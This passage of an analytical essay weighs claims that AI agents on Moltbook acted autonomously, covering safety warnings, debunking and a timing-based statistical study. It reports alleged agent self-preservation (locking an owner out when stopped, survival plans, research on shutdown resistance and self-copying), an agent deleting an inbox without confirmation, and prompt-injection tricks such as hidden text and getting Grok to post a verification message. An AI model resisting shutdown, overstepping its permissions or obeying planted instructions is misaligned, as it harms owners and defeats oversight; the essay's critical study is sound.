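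A few projects lasted, including Crustafarianism and eudaemon_0's campaign for private messaging. Alexander guessed, "without conclusive evidence", that most of these had an owner's guidance or a standing prompt behind them. He therefore disbelieved the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism, who said it had done so "while I slept". Outsiders can't check who is right, because only the owner has the logs.

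Alexander also looked for the prompts that owners had given their agents, which hardly anyone else tried. He found three by searching X, and a fourth that an agent had posted about. Most were variants of "be crazy" or "go viral". Four is a very small sample, and owners who gave more detailed orders may not have shared them. But a person who tells an agent to go viral has given it its aim, even if the agent comes up with the religion by itself.

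Alexander accepted that agents acted unsupervised and had some choice of topic, but he mostly denied that they had lasting aims of their own. He expected this to change. He wrote that time horizons were doubling about every five months, which would take them from four hours to sixteen within ten months. He was also unsure whether the models' safety training would hold if their pretend plotting ever became competent.

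### Newsletters that announced a breakthrough

Smaller newsletters were less careful. AI Breakfast wrote on 2 February that the AI world was witnessing "a surreal milestone", a network where models "interact, debate, and self-organize without any human posting". The claim about human posting is false, since anyone with an API key could post. The newsletter also reported that agents had created an encrypted language, though other outlets had found only proposals for one, and attributed the rise of the MOLT token to agents rewarding each other for good code. It discussed security at length but did not mention what owners told their agents to say.

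Natural 20's *Moltbook and the Arrival of the Singularity* omitted even Musk's qualifier, "very early stages", from its title. Willison had called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet. A passage on the blog A Learning a Day (2026) called it "the most important one", on the grounds that agents, free of advertising and engagement metrics, had achieved "coordination that works". Alexander saw spam on hundreds of posts the same weekend, and only feeble attempts by agents to deal with it.

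Quanta Bits' *The OpenClaw Moment* discusses an agent called Dominus that had wondered whether it was really fascinated or only producing the right words. The writer notes that such musings are in the training data, but in the next sentence still calls "the speed and autonomy of it" striking. Speed doesn't show who picked the subjects. The writer also says the agents had made more than 35,000 posts by Friday morning, "all without human supervision". Willison's screenshot from that Friday shows about that many agents but far fewer posts, so the writer may have mixed up the two.

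Claims about OpenClaw itself were better supported. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a researcher at IBM, argued that OpenClaw challenges the idea that one provider must control an agent's model, memory, tools and security for the agent to work reliably. According to IBM's summary, she said the software shows that people can build agents with "true autonomy". In context, this means agents that do useful work with full access to a computer. OpenClaw did offer that, although its reliability was debatable. *Agents Unleashed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the big change as still to come and called OpenClaw a "glimpse" of agents working "with little input from humans".

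The claim closest to Skynet appeared in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68*. The newsletter states that agents "decide autonomously whether to post or comment". This is true of an agent on a timer, in the limited sense that the model's output determines whether it posts. The newsletter also calls Moltbook's results "a harbinger" and lists several worrying cases. In one, an owner told an agent to "save the environment". The agent began spamming other agents with eco-friendly advice, and when the owner tried to stop it, it allegedly locked the owner out of every account until someone unplugged the computer.

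If that happened, it would be the best example anyone produced of an agent pursuing an aim that no person gave it, because a person supplied the environmental goal but nobody asked the agent to resist being stopped. Few who looked closely believed the whole story. Alexander dismissed it because it required far more skill than any other agent on the site had shown, and because hardly anybody gives an assistant such a prompt. Mowshowitz guessed that the owner had staged it as a joke that then got partly out of hand. The Center for AI Safety listed the case under the heading "Posts reveal troubling agent behaviors", though it wrote "allegedly" and warned that pranksters or prompting might be behind the posts.

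Small Wars Journal's *Moltbook and the Rise of Networked AI Agents* (2026), introducing two videos, announces a "phase shift" in which agents generate unsettling themes "without explicit human direction". Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes the opposite view from MIT Technology Review, where Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

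Greyling and the Small Wars Journal text both go too far. Greyling is wrong about individual posts, because an agent on a timer could write a post nobody had asked for. But a person had set up that agent, sometimes with a prompt to be provocative. The Small Wars Journal text says the episodes "do not indicate belief or intent", so the phase shift it describes is a change in how many agents were talking to each other and how fast.

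## Scientists' and campaigners' warnings about losing control of AI

Some scientists and campaigners were more concerned about what more capable agents might do later than about what Moltbook's agents had done. Their warnings could be right even if Moltbook was a poor example or a manifesto posted there was faked. But several of them also cited the viral posts as evidence that people were already losing control, and that claim depends on whether agents or people wrote the posts.

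### Warnings that relied on the viral posts

Few academics took the posts as literally as David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University. In *The emergent societal implications of AI agent swarms*, a comment published on 2 February, Reid wrote that people were now "observing artificial societies" and asked whether anyone was prepared for what happens when machines "start talking to each other".

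Reid's most serious evidence was that agents had begun to use "ROT13 encryption" after noticing that people were watching. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "uryyb", and applying it again restores the original. People on internet forums have long used it to hide punchlines and spoilers. Reid calls it "a primitive but genuine form of digital counter-surveillance", but anyone can decode it in seconds, so it would have hidden little even if agents used it without being told to.

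Reid also writes that the agents' culture spread "without human mediation", but gives no evidence about what their owners had told them. If people prompted the religion and the coded messages, these are weak evidence of an artificial society. That would not affect the security part of the comment, which mentions more than 1,800 exposed OpenClaw installations that were leaking API keys, passwords and months of private conversations.

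In Moltbook's first days, PauseAI, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, wrote *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment*, with the subheading "This isn't the apocalypse but it is a step closer". The group concedes that people may have engineered some of the posts in the headlines, but argues that the majority "do seem to be" authentic and that, given the scale of the platform, "this moment signals a milestone".

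PauseAI's main evidence is a list of top posts, including a call to "break free from human control" with 3,676 comments. This is a bad sample, because Zvi Mowshowitz, the source of PauseAI's caveat about human engineering, thought the most viral posts were the most likely to be fake. The top posts could be fake even if most of the site is authentic.

PauseAI also states as fact that AIs have locked people out of their accounts "in some cases". This seems to come from a single alleged incident, involving the agent told to save the environment. Few people who looked closely at that story believed it.

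The same post also makes a forecast that does not depend on Moltbook. PauseAI expects that the next generation of AI may be able to copy itself to other computers without anyone knowing. Such a system could harm people without malice, because they stood in the way of some arbitrary goal. A commenter, apparently from the group, wrote below the post that the event itself involved "at most mundane harms" and was an "illustrative example". Using Moltbook as an illustration is fair, but PauseAI goes further in the post by calling the site a milestone.

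The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, the newsletter issue that carried the lockout story, has a similar mixture. In one of its examples, an agent reflected on its dependence on humans and listed what it would need to survive without them. The list included money, decentralised infrastructure, portable memory and a dead man's switch, which triggers when someone stops responding.

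The newsletter finds such posts troubling partly because they "align with long-standing AI safety concerns". This resemblance is weak evidence that an agent was planning anything, because those concerns are widely discussed online and a language model's training data will have included them. A prankster who wanted to frighten people would also pick the same themes.

The newsletter gives two reasons to see Moltbook as a sign of things to come. The first is that watching agents interact can give "a sharper sense of an individual agent's propensities". This only works if the observer knows what the owner asked for, because an agent told to go viral may write a survival plan for that reason alone. The second, more convincing reason is that Moltbook shows how easily a society of loosely controlled AI systems could come about. Regardless of who wrote the famous posts, Schlicht built the site quickly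 with an agent's help, and thousands of owners connected their agents within days.

### Krueger's argument in the Guardian

The most developed warning came on 6 March, after reporters had found that people were behind some of the posts. In *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026), an opinion piece in the Guardian, David Krueger begins by claiming that AI is "en route to artificial life" and offers Moltbook as "Exhibit A". Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI.

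Krueger concedes that owners instruct their agents and that people have impersonated agents to advertise products. Krueger also concedes that the account "evil", which posted the manifesto about purging humanity, is "probably someone's idea of a sick joke", and likens it to ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody set up in 2023 with the goal of destroying humanity. But Krueger argues that the upvotes and sympathetic comments are "presumably coming from other AIs".

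Krueger's presumption about the votes is shaky. Anyone with an API key could vote or comment by script, and one security researcher used a single agent to register a huge number of accounts. Even a vote that a model did cast needn't mean agreement. If Krueger is wrong about the votes, Moltbook is a poor first example for the argument, most of which is about something else.

Its next premise is that people are handing control to agents that can act. Krueger's best example is Summer Yue, who directs alignment work (research on making AI do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Krueger adds that Anthropic admitted using its latest model "extensively" to write its own safety testing code, "under time pressure".

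The inbox story is better evidence than anything in the manifesto because Yue told it herself, it was embarrassing for someone in her job, and the harm came from an action rather than a piece of text. It is also a small example of losing control that doesn't depend on the agent having wanted anything.

Krueger also cites research on how AI systems respond to being shut down or modified. Some systems misrepresented their goals, tried to copy themselves, disabled shutdown mechanisms and disobeyed direct instructions. Krueger writes that these findings, combined with people's willingness to hand over control, mean "the pieces are falling into place" for AI that can survive and reproduce by itself.

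That research doesn't depend on Moltbook, so it stands even if people wrote every viral post. But a system that sometimes resists shutdown may be unable to keep itself running for long without people. Krueger mostly relies on the authority of the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of AI companies to support the further step from AI that can survive alone to humanity losing control. Their concern is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't explain how humanity would lose control.

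Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published in September, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which said that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. OpenClaw agents already had a lot of access, because their owners gave it to them. They were much worse at long-term planning, judging by how quickly they abandoned their projects on Moltbook.

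Only after all this does Krueger write that projects like Moltbook "could create a breeding ground for rogue AI", meaning AI that acts outside anyone's control. Krueger gives two reasons:

- Agents on the site often discuss their reliance on humans and the prospect of being shut down.
- Agents that seem safe in isolation may behave dangerously in a crowd of other agents. Developers can't test for this properly, because new ideas and trends keep emerging in any social setting and no test environment can represent them all.

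How often agents bring up shutdown is weak evidence about the agents themselves if their owners prompted the posts. Moltbook's instruction file also encouraged talk about life as an agent. The point about testing would apply even if the agents discussed only spreadsheets, because it doesn't depend on what they post.

Krueger's worry also looks less speculative than it did in March. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that models which attacked the research platform Hugging Face had coordinated undetected through message boards. This is much stronger evidence for that worry than the lobster religion on Moltbook.

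Krueger wants enforceable international limits on how capable AI may become, because agents are easy to build. Regulators could require each AI system to have a narrow purpose and demand evidence that it is fit for that purpose. But stopping people from giving agents too much control would be difficult, because the software that turns a chatbot into an agent is open source, as are many powerful models. A reader could accept the point about testing and still prefer tighter rules on agents, since the case for a general limit rests on the more distant danger of AI that can survive by itself.

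### Unpredictable agents without hostile aims

Other researchers thought agents could be dangerous without wanting to rebel. In NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026), Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, suggests thinking of agents as animals. He says the danger is that an agent can make "independent decisions, which you do not anticipate". A dog's owner may train it and choose when to let it off the lead, but the dog may still bite someone unexpectedly.

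The comparison is useful because it allows for the owner's influence, which NPR had just mentioned, without assuming that the owner controls everything. It also fits the case of Yue's inbox. Yampolskiy then predicts that agents will start an economy and "maybe, criminal gangs". He offers no evidence for the gangs, and says he doesn't know whether agents will try to hack computers or steal cryptocurrency. He recommends regulation, supervision and monitoring, which would make sense even if agents never form gangs.

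Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University who studies AI consciousness, was not surprised by Moltbook. In the Nautilus interview *ChatGPT Gave Out My Office Address. Then Someone Showed Up*, Schneider says that "the bots aren't conscious" and that they talk about religion and revolution because they learned from people. Schneider also suspects that people, probably including students from Schneider's own lab, wrote some of the posts for fun.

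Schneider worries about how AI agents behave in large groups. Colleagues who are each pleasant can be dysfunctional as a team, and there is "nothing mystical" about it. Similarly, agents from different companies may each pass their tests and then do something unexpected when they meet. Researchers already struggle to understand what goes on inside one language model, and when several interact, Schneider says, "there's a new black box".

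Schneider had made this argument well before Moltbook opened. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) describes an "AI Megasystem Control Problem", in which separate commercial AI services might organise themselves into larger systems that are opaque and "weakly emergent", and the usual ways of aligning a single AI might not work on these systems. Roughly, behaviour is weakly emergent if, like a traffic jam, it results entirely from the parts and their interactions but is very hard to predict without letting the system run.

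Schneider thinks AI could become dangerous before it matches people at everything. Schneider calls today's models "savant systems", far better than people at some things and much worse at others, and thinks a network of them could cause trouble despite these weaknesses. More familiar accounts of losing control instead involve one AI that becomes as capable as a person in every respect and then rapidly improves itself.

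The argument came before the viral posts, so it stands even if people wrote all of them. But Moltbook supports it less than Schneider suggests. Schneider tells Nautilus that interaction between bots has unforeseen consequences and gives data leaks on Moltbook as an example. The big leak happened because the site was mistakenly built with its database open to anyone on the internet, which would have exposed the same data even if the agents had never interacted.

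Unpredictable behaviour isn't always harmful. Schneider says interaction can make a group stronger or weaker, and most of the agents' joint projects on Moltbook fizzled out. Schneider calls the site a "tinkertoy case" because it is a single platform that somebody could switch off. Agents from rival companies spread across the internet would be much harder to control. Schneider's proposed remedies include an independent safety board with access to what happens inside the models.

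Schneider is also wary of helping the industry. When experts sit around discussing superintelligence and consciousness, Schneider says, "we're just selling stock for these companies". Schneider sees a more immediate danger in chatbots that learn a user's personality and keep the person hooked. Some users believed their chatbot was alive, and ChatGPT had encouraged them to contact Schneider. One turned up at Schneider's office.

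### Marcus's security warning

In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, Gary Marcus called the agent software a "disaster waiting to happen" and Moltbook "an accident waiting to happen". Marcus, who thinks language models are too unreliable to trust with this much access, was mainly worried about security and privacy, though the first phrase sounds like a prediction of an AI uprising, especially in Roytburg's headline about AI leaders begging people to stay away.

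Marcus reasons from the example of AutoGPT, an earlier program that also let a language model act on the internet. It was briefly popular in 2023, and Marcus warned the US Senate that it might have "drastic and difficult to predict security consequences". It did little damage, partly because it was so unreliable. It got stuck in loops and reported finishing tasks that it hadn't finished. OpenClaw uses the same kind of model and has, in the words of the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, "more access and worse consequences".

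Hamiel explains that an agent operates "as you". A phone normally stops apps from reading each other's data, and a browser stops one website from reading what a person has open on another. An agent with its owner's passwords can bypass both protections. An attacker then only has to trick the agent, for example with white text on a white background, which the model reads but a person doesn't see.

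In a version of the essay published on 5 February, Marcus (2026) adds a finding by the researcher Michael Riegler that attempts at such tricks made up 2.6% of Moltbook's content. One post read "Hello all! happy to be here" and contained a hidden request for upvotes. The request was fairly harmless, but it is another reason to doubt that the manifesto's upvotes showed agreement among agents.

Marcus suggests that the posts about private languages "could simply be the creation of human pranksters". This would remove some of the evidence for most of the other warnings, but for Marcus it makes matters worse, because a person who can post as an agent can also plant instructions for other agents to read. The Cascade Institute's *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook* similarly describes the site as "a theatre" in which AI plays an emerging superintelligence at people's prompting, but it warns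 against dismissing the site and identifies security as a primary risk.

Marcus's advice was to avoid OpenClaw altogether, and not to type a password on the computer of a friend who has it installed.

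## Checks by reporters and security researchers on who was posting

Marcus only suspected that pranksters had written some of the posts. Others investigated, mostly in the week after the site went viral. Some traced screenshots back to their source, some posed as agents, and a hacker and a security firm each got into Moltbook's database. Their findings made the frightening posts much less frightening, but people who repeated the findings often overstated them.

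Part of the trouble was that people used "fake" to mean different things. A screenshot could show a post that had never been on Moltbook, a person could have typed a real post under an agent's name, or a language model could have written a post because its owner had asked for something alarming. A post of the last kind is fake only to a reader who thought nobody had requested it. In the AP story that Fortune ran, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the site as probably a mixture of text by people, text by AI, and text that AI wrote after a person had steered it towards a topic.

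### Tracing the viral screenshots

In the best-known check, Stewart traced two of the three most viral screenshots about private communication to people marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed "a post that doesn't exist". He wrote on X that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake", a warning that Live Science and many other outlets quoted.

He had no obvious reason to play the posts down. His employer studies the dangers of AI, and he told AP that autonomous agents are "not science fiction". In *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, a report for the tech site The Verge, Field (2026) quotes him as saying that AI scheming is real and may get worse. He cited research in which OpenAI's models tried to avoid shutdown and Anthropic's seemed to behave differently when they recognised a test. But he objected that owners can steer their agents on Moltbook, so it's "just not a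 very clean experiment for observing AI behavior".

The link to messaging apps is better evidence of a motive than of who wrote the posts. Someone who sells such an app benefits when agents seem to want private messaging, and can tell an agent to ask for it. But an agent that regularly helps build or promote the app might also raise the subject without being told to, much as the agent with the prayer reminders offered an Islamic perspective on another agent's post. Stewart allowed for some of this when he told Field that people seemed to have written the posts or "at the very least directed" them.

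The missing post is stronger evidence, because the likeliest explanation is that somebody made up the screenshot. (Somebody could also have deleted a real post.)

All three screenshots shared one theme, and none was the manifesto about purging humanity. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot* nevertheless finds "pretty convincing evidence" that people had faked or deliberately prompted "the most viral posts from Moltbook". Besides Stewart, it cites the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly, who said that some people were playing on fears of a *Terminator* scenario. But O'Reilly had told Field that he only suspected people were behind some of the viral posts and hadn't yet investigated.

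Platformer lists more fakes among the popular posts about Moltbook on X. In one, an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Another purported to show a test that agents had devised to keep humans out, which required clicking a button 10,000 times in under a second. Platformer doesn't explain how anyone established that these were fake, though the second reads like a joke. Because both circulated on X, they are much better evidence of what the public saw than of what agents were posting on Moltbook.

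On 1 February, Moltbook's own X account suggested that agents may start communicating "where you can't see so we have a bit more privacy", ending the post with a lobster emoji. Engadget reproduced the post in *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* Schlicht had put his agent in charge of running the site, so it isn't clear whether a person wrote the post.

The people tracing posts paid less attention to those that were openly hostile to humans. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks misinformation, traced some of these to human users, though it is unclear how many, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Slashdot. The Post drew a much broader conclusion, that "human puppeteers" had been putting on a show.

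### People who said they had written the posts

Other evidence came from users who admitted directing their bots. On 1 February an X user called KookCapitalLLC published screenshots of how they had told their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity", the Daily Dot reported. This was an example of a Skynet-style post made at a person's request. The user also said that everything on Moltbook was "just humans posting through the backend", but one person instructing one bot doesn't show that.

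Science News Explores reports that several people admitted to role-playing as bots in some of the most viral posts, and that some took credit for the lobster religion. It gives no proof of these confessions. They are plausible because posing as a bot was easy, but someone could also falsely claim a famous post to get attention.

Michael Riegler, the researcher who counted hidden instructions on the site, described a case to Science News Explores that sounded even more like Skynet. A project called Molt Bunker promised to free agents from people, so that nobody could delete them and they could copy themselves without limit. Riegler found this "a bit scary" and looked into it. He concluded it was probably a sophisticated cryptocurrency scam, in which agents would pay to survive and whoever ran the scheme would keep the money.

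Molt Bunker hadn't appeared on Moltbook when Riegler described it, and his account of the motive is an informed guess. But it fits what Stewart found. In both cases, a text about agents escaping human control seems to have come from a person with something to sell.

Riegler also explained that an owner only has to tell an agent to make a church, and it will make one. Anyone who doesn't know about the instruction will see what looks like a religion founded by AI.

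### Reporters and researchers who posed as agents

Reece Rogers of Wired tested Moltbook's rule against human posters by breaking it, and published the results on 3 February. Engadget reports that he found it pretty easy to pass as a bot with some help from ChatGPT. He was only one reporter, and he had a professional reason to try, but if it took little effort, anyone who wanted to make a joke or promote a token could have done the same.

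Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes how a researcher at the security firm also went undercover. The researcher registered a few accounts and worried at first that a typing mistake would reveal a human was posting, but nobody seemed to notice. The first post, an introduction, got no reply. The second, in a busier forum, immediately got three replies, all spam. One invited the newcomer to join a church by running a command, another asked for a cryptocurrency wallet for a bet, and the third advertised a marketplace for bots.

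The researcher then posted several interview requests, asking agents questions such as what was the best thing about their human. These drew more spam, then some seemingly genuine answers. Some included the owners' first names, and one mentioned cameras in a chicken coop. The researcher also tried to get agents to run a command or reveal details of their computers, with "minimal success", but did get some information.

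One of the researcher's accounts joined the church, presumably the lobster one, so at least one member of an agents' religion was a person. The researcher's software could also upvote comments at random, which is another reason to doubt that votes on Moltbook reflect the opinions of AI systems.

Tenable's experiment couldn't determine what share of accounts were agents, people in disguise or spam bots, and Tenable says there is "no easy way" to tell. The researcher guesses that posts over a certain length with certain formatting came from real agents. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it would fail if a person had a chatbot write a post and then submitted it by hand. The researcher did not think that people were doing everything, and saw "some evidence" of agents creating projects without their owners' input.

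O'Reilly also impersonated Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Moltbook required owners to post a verification message as proof that a human owned the account, and O'Reilly tricked Grok into posting one for him. This gave him control of a verified Moltbook account named Grok-1, which appeared to belong to the chatbot.

O'Reilly told Field that the share of posts written by people was "close to impossible to measure". Posts reach the site as requests from other programs, he said, "so who knows what generated it before it got there". If the people who posed as agents could pass unnoticed, readers of the site could not have counted the others who did.

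### The post that Karpathy shared

The most influential debunking was Will Douglas Heaven's article "Moltbook was peak AI theater", which MIT Technology Review published on 6 February. In a passage that Schneier quotes, Heaven wrote that, as "many people have pointed out", people posing as bots had posted many of the viral comments. He added that people directed even the posts that bots wrote, which he described as "more puppetry than autonomy".

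The claim that the agents are puppets is about what should count as autonomy, so tracing the posts could not confirm or refute it. Because a puppeteer decides each movement, the comparison fits an agent whose owner has ordered an uprising better than one that answers a stranger's post on a timer.

Heaven's MIT Technology Review article became best known for its claim that one post, the plea for private spaces that had impressed Karpathy, was fake. Business Today treats the claim as the magazine's own finding, and NDTV likewise reports that a "review found" the post to be fake. Both repeat the firm wording that the magazine later softened.

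There are at least three accounts of where the post came from, and they don't fit together well:

- A person wrote it while pretending to be a bot, as Heaven first reported.
- It came from the agent eudaemon_0, which claimed it. That agent's owner had made the messaging app it recommended, so the post may have been an advertisement, a sincere product of the agent's everyday work, or some of each.
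- Peter Girnus, an X user, wrote it in 20 minutes. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* repeats this claim, with the caution "if what Girnus claims is true", and offers nothing to back it up.

The second account is the best supported, because it matches both the agent's claim and the pattern that Stewart found. It doesn't establish who composed the sentences, which only the owner's records of what the agent had been told could settle. Girnus's account has the least support. If he did write the post, it is hard to see why another person's agent would have claimed it, or why the post would have suited that person's business so well.

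Whoever wrote the post said, "Every time we coordinate, we perform for a public audience." Heaven called this claim "on the money", since Moltbook had been "one big performance".

Complex reported that people were responsible for "the majority of [Moltbook's] most viral content", a stronger claim than any of the checks supported. Such claims spread much as the alarming ones had, with writers taking a finding about one or a few posts, dropping the qualifications, and applying it to the whole site.

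### The exposed database

404 Media reported on 31 January that security researcher O'Reilly had discovered that Moltbook left every registered agent's API key in a database open to the public. The reporters saw the list of keys and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the flaw to change his Moltbook account.

O'Reilly had already contacted Schlicht about a different weakness and offered to help. According to O'Reilly, Schlicht answered, "I'm just going to give everything to AI", and asked him to send whatever he had. O'Reilly sent some instructions for the AI. He found the open database during the next day, while he was waiting for a reply. He said a very small change to its settings would have protected the keys.

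The security firm Wiz independently found the same security hole. In *Hacking Moltbook*, published on 2 February, Wiz reports that its researchers needed only minutes and could alter the database as well as read it. They tested this by replacing the text of an existing post with a notice about the test. An outsider could therefore have rewritten a real agent's post, and later readers would have had no way of knowing.

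Rogers and the Tenable researcher showed with their own accounts that a person could pose as an agent without using the open database. The database also made it possible to pose as somebody else's agent. It contained the keys to the connected agents, including Karpathy's. O'Reilly suggested that a malicious person might have used Karpathy's key to publish, for example, fake opinions about AI safety that appeared to come from one of the best-known people in the field.

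This also weakens owners' testimony. An owner might truthfully say that they never asked their agent for a post that appeared overnight, but during those days a stranger could have written it. The owner would need the agent's own logs to show that the agent had sent it.

According to Wiz's timeline, its researchers first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook blocked access to the keys and the owners' email addresses at 23:29, but outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44 on 1 February. Wiz then found another exposed list of 29,631 email addresses, belonging to people who had signed up for a planned product. The last repair came at 01:00. Anyone who had already copied a key could presumably have kept using it until Moltbook reset all the keys during the outage that followed. O'Reilly's description suggests that the protection had never been in place. If so, the site was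 vulnerable throughout the period when the most famous posts appeared.

Neither 404 Media nor Wiz reports finding anyone who had used the security flaw to plant a post. Wiz writes that the exposure "raises questions about the integrity of all platform content", including votes and the scores that accounts earn from them. That concern is fair, but it isn't evidence that any particular post was planted. 404 Media is similarly careful, writing that it's "impossible to know" how many of the posts came from an AI.

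The database also held 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents, an obvious place for any secret plotting. Wiz looked through the messages to see how agents dealt with each other. It reported that some had sent each other passwords for outside services, including keys for OpenAI's models, but it mentioned no conspiracy. Because Wiz was looking for security problems and has since deleted the data, this is only modest evidence that there was nothing sinister to find, though it is more than anyone produced for the opposite view.

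### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Wiz's most quoted finding was that Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, while its database listed about 17,000 human owners. That is an average of roughly 88 agents per owner.

That average undercuts the headlines about a million and a half AI agents gathering in one place. Moltbook had no limit on how fast anyone could register accounts and no way to check that an AI was behind any of them. The Daily Wire reports that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who led the work, had registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself. Without those, the average falls to about 59. AP reported that a Wiz researcher had an agent register a million accounts. If the total included all of those, the average without them would be about 29.

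Even these lower averages probably misrepresent the typical owner. Accounts existed before anyone claimed them, so many of the 1.5 million may have had no owner in the database. Only 55,932 accounts are known to have posted or commented by 10 February, a little over three for each of the 17,000 owners. The number of owners had surely grown by then, which would lower the average further. Many owners may have had a single agent, while a few people with scripts produced most of the registrations.

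Seventeen thousand people is still a large number for a site a few days old, so the lower figures don't refute Clark's and Karpathy's point about scale.

The 88-to-one ratio of agents to owners doesn't show who wrote the posts, since it would be the same whether the owners had dictated all of them or none. If anything, a high ratio is a sign of automation, because a person can easily type every post for one agent but has to leave most of the writing to software when running several hundred.

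Wiz's conclusion that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" is ambiguous, because operating a bot can mean just starting it and leaving it to post by itself. The Daily Wire wrote more cautiously that much of the activity "may have" been people running fleets, but its wording has the same ambiguity. Readers could easily take either statement to mean that people had written most of the posts, but Wiz didn't examine whether they had.

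The ratio of accounts to owners matters for the claim that agents shared hostile aims. If one person can run hundreds of accounts, a hundred accounts cheering for a manifesto may be one person's joke. Moltbook's public pages offered no reliable way to tell whether the accounts had different owners.

### Could people have typed it all?

Before most of these checks appeared, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that there were "too many comments too quickly" for people to be behind every one.

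Engadget counted 1.4 million comments in the first days of February. That is about 82 for each of the 17,000 owners, or perhaps fifteen a day, which a determined person could write by hand. It's very hard to believe that thousands of people did so for most of a week, but the total doesn't rule it out.

The speed is better evidence. It shows that software was posting, though not whether an agent had chosen what to write. At 3:30 in the morning, Alexander watched several new forums appear every minute, and the Tenable researcher's second post drew three replies at once. Large numbers of people don't behave like that. But those three replies were all spam, which a simple script can send without a language model.

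Alexander also wondered whether Moltbook's operator had set one AI to invent amusing forums in bulk. He found that many of the welcome posts came from different, ordinary-looking accounts, and wrote, "Unless the conspiracy goes really deep, I think they're for real." Wiz's later findings weaken that check, because one person with a script could have created a great many different-looking accounts.

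The most direct evidence on Alexander's side comes from people who sent in their own agents. Alexander's agent wrote comments much like all the others. In March, The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves?* (2026) described a reporter trying the same thing. The agent wrote every word with little direction, but the reporter approved each post before it went up, so it would be misleading to call the posts either human or autonomous.

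Like Rogers's and Tenable's checks, these trials don't show how often people posed as agents or prompted their posts, because none of the checks established who had written a representative sample of posts. A few people showed that they could pass as agents, and a few others showed that agents could produce typical Moltbook posts with little help. People certainly posed as agents on some occasions and prompted some of the alarming posts.

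## Statistical studies of the posts

While reporters and security firms had checked individual posts and accounts, academics downloaded hundreds of thousands of posts and looked for patterns in when accounts posted, what they wrote about and who replied to whom. The best known of these studies is *The Moltbook Illusion*, in which Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to tell from the timing of posts which agents had a person intervening. Li posted a first version on 7 February 2026 and later extended the study to cover 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days.

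Li concluded that the viral stories about conscious, religious and hostile agents were "overwhelmingly human-driven", which would mean that the agents behind the headlines weren't acting on their own. Li's evidence is much weaker than this conclusion, but its faults mostly leave the question open and do little to support the Skynet comparison.

### Measuring how evenly an agent posts

Li uses the coefficient of variation to measure how far an agent departs from the even rhythm of its heartbeat timer. This is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap, and it is zero when posts are evenly spaced. The standard deviation measures how much the gaps typically differ from their average, and dividing by the mean allows comparison between an agent that posts hourly and one that posts twice a day.

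Below 0.5, an account counts as autonomous. Above 1, it counts as human-influenced, and anything between is "mixed". Three made-up accounts show how this works:

| Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 | Autonomous |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 28 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 1.09 | Human-influenced |

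The account in the last row counts as human-influenced even though four of its five gaps are identical. It could be an agent on a four-hour timer that skipped a day because its owner's laptop was off.

By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little for Li to classify, so the method identified only about 2.7% of all accounts as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced.

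An agent can also visit the site on schedule and decide not to post. If it checks Moltbook exactly every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits, its coefficient over a long run will be about 0.71, which is "mixed". (If the chance of posting on each visit is p, the coefficient is the square root of 1 − p.) The agent would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous.

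Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a philosopher's study of three Moltbook agents, argues that irregular posting is only weak evidence of human involvement, because an agent's timing can vary for other reasons. An agent may wake because another agent mentioned it, reach a limit on how fast it can post, or stop because its owner has used up their paid access to the model. Lewis accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation.

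At best, the coefficient can detect an owner who keeps intervening, but not what the owner asked for at the start, for example in SOUL.md.

A bigger problem may be the site's shutdown after the database exposure. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours in the middle of the study, so every account that posted both before and after has a gap of at least that length. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for this one. If it stayed in the data, an agent that posted every four hours except during the shutdown would score about 1.34 with 30 regular gaps. Its score would stay above 1 with as many as 76 regular gaps, more than would fit into the fourteen days. The method would then class the agent as human-influenced only because it had posted both before and after the shutdown.

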